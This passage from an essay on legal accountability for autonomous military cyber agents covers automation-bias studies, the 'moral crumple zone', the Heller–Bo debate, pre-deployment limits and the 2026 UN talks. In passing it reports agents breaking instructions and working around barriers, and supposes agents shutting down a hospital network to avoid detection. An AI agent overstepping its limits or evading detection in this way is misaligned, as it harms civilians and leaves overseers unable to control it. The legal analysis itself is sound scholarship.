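Experiments suggest that an approver will miss many errors even when the evidence is on the screen. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, put students in a simple flight simulator and asked them to respond to events on its instruments. Half had an automated aid that announced events and was usually reliable. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended something the other instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it in roughly two thirds of cases.

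The participants were students using a 1990s aid with nothing at stake, so the percentages should not be applied to a cyber unit. The more useful finding is that people with a good aid stopped checking the instruments. An armed force should expect the same of its personnel if its agents usually work correctly.

A newer experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), is relevant to the design of approval requests. It randomly varied the conditions under which 2,784 people checked AI-generated suggestions in an annotation task. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it. The task was far from warfare, but an operator who must write a new plan after every refusal has the same incentive to approve.

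### Why the approver may be blamed anyway

An investigator will find 6,000 machine actions and six human decisions in the records, with a name and a time for each decision. Unlike the approver at the time, the investigator also knows which log entry mattered.

*Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), by the international law researcher Marta Bo, cites Madeleine Clare Elish's research on aviation accidents. Elish found that pilots remained responsible even as automated systems took over more control of the flight. She calls an operator in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

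In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking while the computer was driving and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but the company had designed a job that required a person to stay alert for hours with almost nothing to do.

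Jonathan Kwik uses the term "forced errors" for mistakes that a person makes but that earlier choices in the system made inevitable. Approving a thousand actions from a one-page summary can be a forced error. Criminal law, properly applied, protects the approver, who lacks intent and knowledge. A court assessing negligence should ask what a reasonable operator would have done with the same screen and the same ten minutes. Military discipline gives less protection, and an armed force that wants to close a case quickly can easily blame the approver.

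The protection does not cover an operator who has seen the agents stray into civilian networks and keeps approving stages unread, because that operator is knowingly taking a risk. The same applies to a superior who set the quota of approvals after being told that nobody could check them.

### The dispute over whether there is a gap

In 2023 the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued in the *Harvard National Security Journal* that the responsibility gap is a poor objection to autonomous weapons. Human soldiers also kill civilians without anyone committing a crime. A soldier may honestly mistake a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank, or a normally reliable missile may malfunction. Heller thinks the gap that machines create matters only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects machines to misidentify targets less often than people do.

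In her reply in the same journal, Bo rejects the comparison because armed forces mostly use AI together with people. Programmers and data labellers shape what a system recommends, its recommendations shape what officers decide, and an error may come from the combination. Her other main objection is that there is no sound benchmark, since statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and an accuracy rate measured on one sample may not hold in a new battle.

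Her second objection is to treating the existing gap as inevitable. She draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's *'Mistakes' in War* (2024), which describes how everyone involved in a strike can believe that someone else made the mistake. The targeting specialist blames the commander's pressure, and the commander blames the intelligence. AI adds people and steps to that chain. Bo expects criminal law to rely less on direct intent and more on failures to supervise and on whether the user could foresee the risk.

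Heller is right about honest mistakes, and the decision not to prosecute the crew that bombed the Kunduz hospital illustrates his point. His test is harder to apply than it seems, however, because the total number of errors depends on the number of operations as well as the error rate. If agents made half as many errors per operation but an armed force ran ten times as many operations, there would be five times as many unpunished errors.

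The comparison also fits the hospital case badly if the log shows that the agents identified the network as medical and shut it down to avoid detection. A soldier who did that could be convicted of a war crime, but when agents do it at level 2 or level 4, there may be nobody to convict. Heller's argument covers accidents that would have gone unpunished anyway, whereas this would be a deliberate wrong if a person had committed it. Such a case is realistic because agents knowingly worked around barriers in the 2026 incidents.

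Bo's foreseeable-risk standard is workable for national offences, but it does not meet the International Criminal Court's requirement of virtual certainty about the consequences. She also argues that control is spread among many people, which leaves open which of them a prosecutor should charge.

Whether a gap exists depends on the kind of responsibility. In version 1, there is no gap in state responsibility at any level, but a gap in individual responsibility begins at level 2. In version 3, the gap can be complete if the volunteers took care and A had no part in the operation.

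### Fixing responsibility before deployment

Most of these problems are easier to solve before the launch than after it.

A written order can name one officer who authorises the task, the agents' access and the limits on what they may do. This establishes who made the key decision, and it shifts attention from the approver to someone with the power to refuse. Attaching the test results makes the order more useful, because the officer's signature then shows that they had those results. But the signature doesn't establish a guilty mind, so an officer who signed after good tests and honestly expected no harm has committed no crime. An armed force could also use the signature to make a scapegoat of a junior officer.

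The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, called on states to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also said that a system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. For the agents in the example, that could mean a list of permitted networks, credentials that expire after six hours and a rule that no agent can shut anything down unasked. If one of these limits were missing, a prosecutor could cite it as the specific safeguard that the Bemba judgment requires them to identify. Setting such limits would also make it easier to prove that A controlled a contractor's operation.

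A limit written only as an instruction is weak, since agents have broken instructions. Even a technical limit can fail through a set-up error, as it did in Anthropic's security exercises. An agent that stays within its limits can still cause harm if the hospital and the army share a network. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a stricter rule. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends that autonomous weapons strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Objects that are military only because of their current use may have returned to civilian use by the time of the strike.

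A complete log held outside the unit makes it harder for State A to blame a system no one can explain, and it may clear the approver. But a 6,000-line log that no one read doesn't prove that anyone knew what it recorded, and State B may never see it.

**Legal review of weapons.** Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A review creates a record of the risks the state knew about, and it can stop an unsuitable system before anyone is hurt. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, no state has publicly disclosed such a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. A state might argue that a general-purpose agent sent to copy files is not a weapon at all. If a unit tests a model in March and launches an updated version in June, the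 first review provides little information about the new version, so the state would need to repeat the review after every significant change.

**State liability without fault.** The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes "war torts", under which states would have to compensate civilians for harm in armed conflict whether or not anyone broke the law. Of the six measures, only this one would make the level of supervision irrelevant to the families. It has a precedent in the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, which makes the launching state absolutely liable for damage on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed. B would still have to show that the operation was A's, so the families in version 3 would gain nothing. No individual would be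 punished, and a rich state might treat payment as a running cost.

**Notice to legislatures.** *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* proposes that governments notify a parliamentary oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive cyber system that can act without real-time human approval and might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the targets and foreseeable harm, and confirm that the government had assessed proportionality and established internally who deployed and commanded the system. To discourage empty paperwork, the committee could hold closed sessions to question the technical staff who carried out the review.

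Notifying legislators would involve people outside the chain of command who have a reason to ask awkward questions, and it needs no treaty. But a government could comply and still tell legislators on the third day about an operation that had finished on the first night, so notice should be due before launch except in emergencies. The paper also compares oversight bodies in six democracies and finds that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude particular operations. American law already requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. This shows that the idea is workable, but also that legislators tend to be told afterwards. The proposal does not cover volunteers.

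### What the UN talks produced in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's expert group adopted a set of "elements" for a future instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

It is doubtful that the elements cover the agents in the example. Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the text describes a combination of weapons and technological components able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without an operator's intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose it was designed for. The agents selected a network and patients died, which favours including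 them. But the combination must contain at least one weapon, and software sent to copy files may not be one.

On accountability, the states agreed most readily that a machine cannot bear responsibility. The expert group had adopted that principle in 2019, and the December 2025 draft repeated that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Pakistan's delegate welcomed the sentence during the final week of talks, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), and Peru praised the same principle in the revised draft a day before adoption. The United States objected to wording that described an object of attack "by" such weapons. Its delegate argued that weapons are not persons and have no object of attack, so the text should describe them as the means people use.

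This consensus rules out the defence that the machine was responsible, but it does not identify which person was. The December draft held states and individuals responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems), but in the hospital case nobody decided on the shutdown. Pakistan wanted the text to also cover the consequences of those decisions, which would be much more useful to State B.

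States disagreed more sharply about how to establish the facts of an incident. The draft required effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents. Russia asked to delete the whole paragraph, calling it interference in domestic affairs, and objected that terms such as traceability and explainability were undefined. Pakistan replied that individual accountability and investigation would be impossible without traceability and explainability. The chair then cut the investigation paragraph to what he called its essence, according to a further United Nations transcript, and deleted another that told states not to make or transfer weapons incapable of lawful use. Austria regretted that deletion, and Chile complained that explainability no longer ranked with predictability, reliability and traceability.

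Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations, and that references to human judgement and control set no standard beyond existing law. A legal adviser can therefore cite the elements as evidence of what states regard as good practice, but not as proof of a new rule.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This is largely true of individuals but too strong for states, since State A remains responsible in version 1 even when nobody is watching. The UN General Assembly is more cautious in resolution 80/57, which stresses that the human role in the use of force is important for ensuring responsibility.

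Governments that want a treaty hoped the review conference in November would order negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from states including the United States and Russia prevented this, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Russia argued that the law of armed conflict already governs these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide whether it will be binding only after it is drafted.
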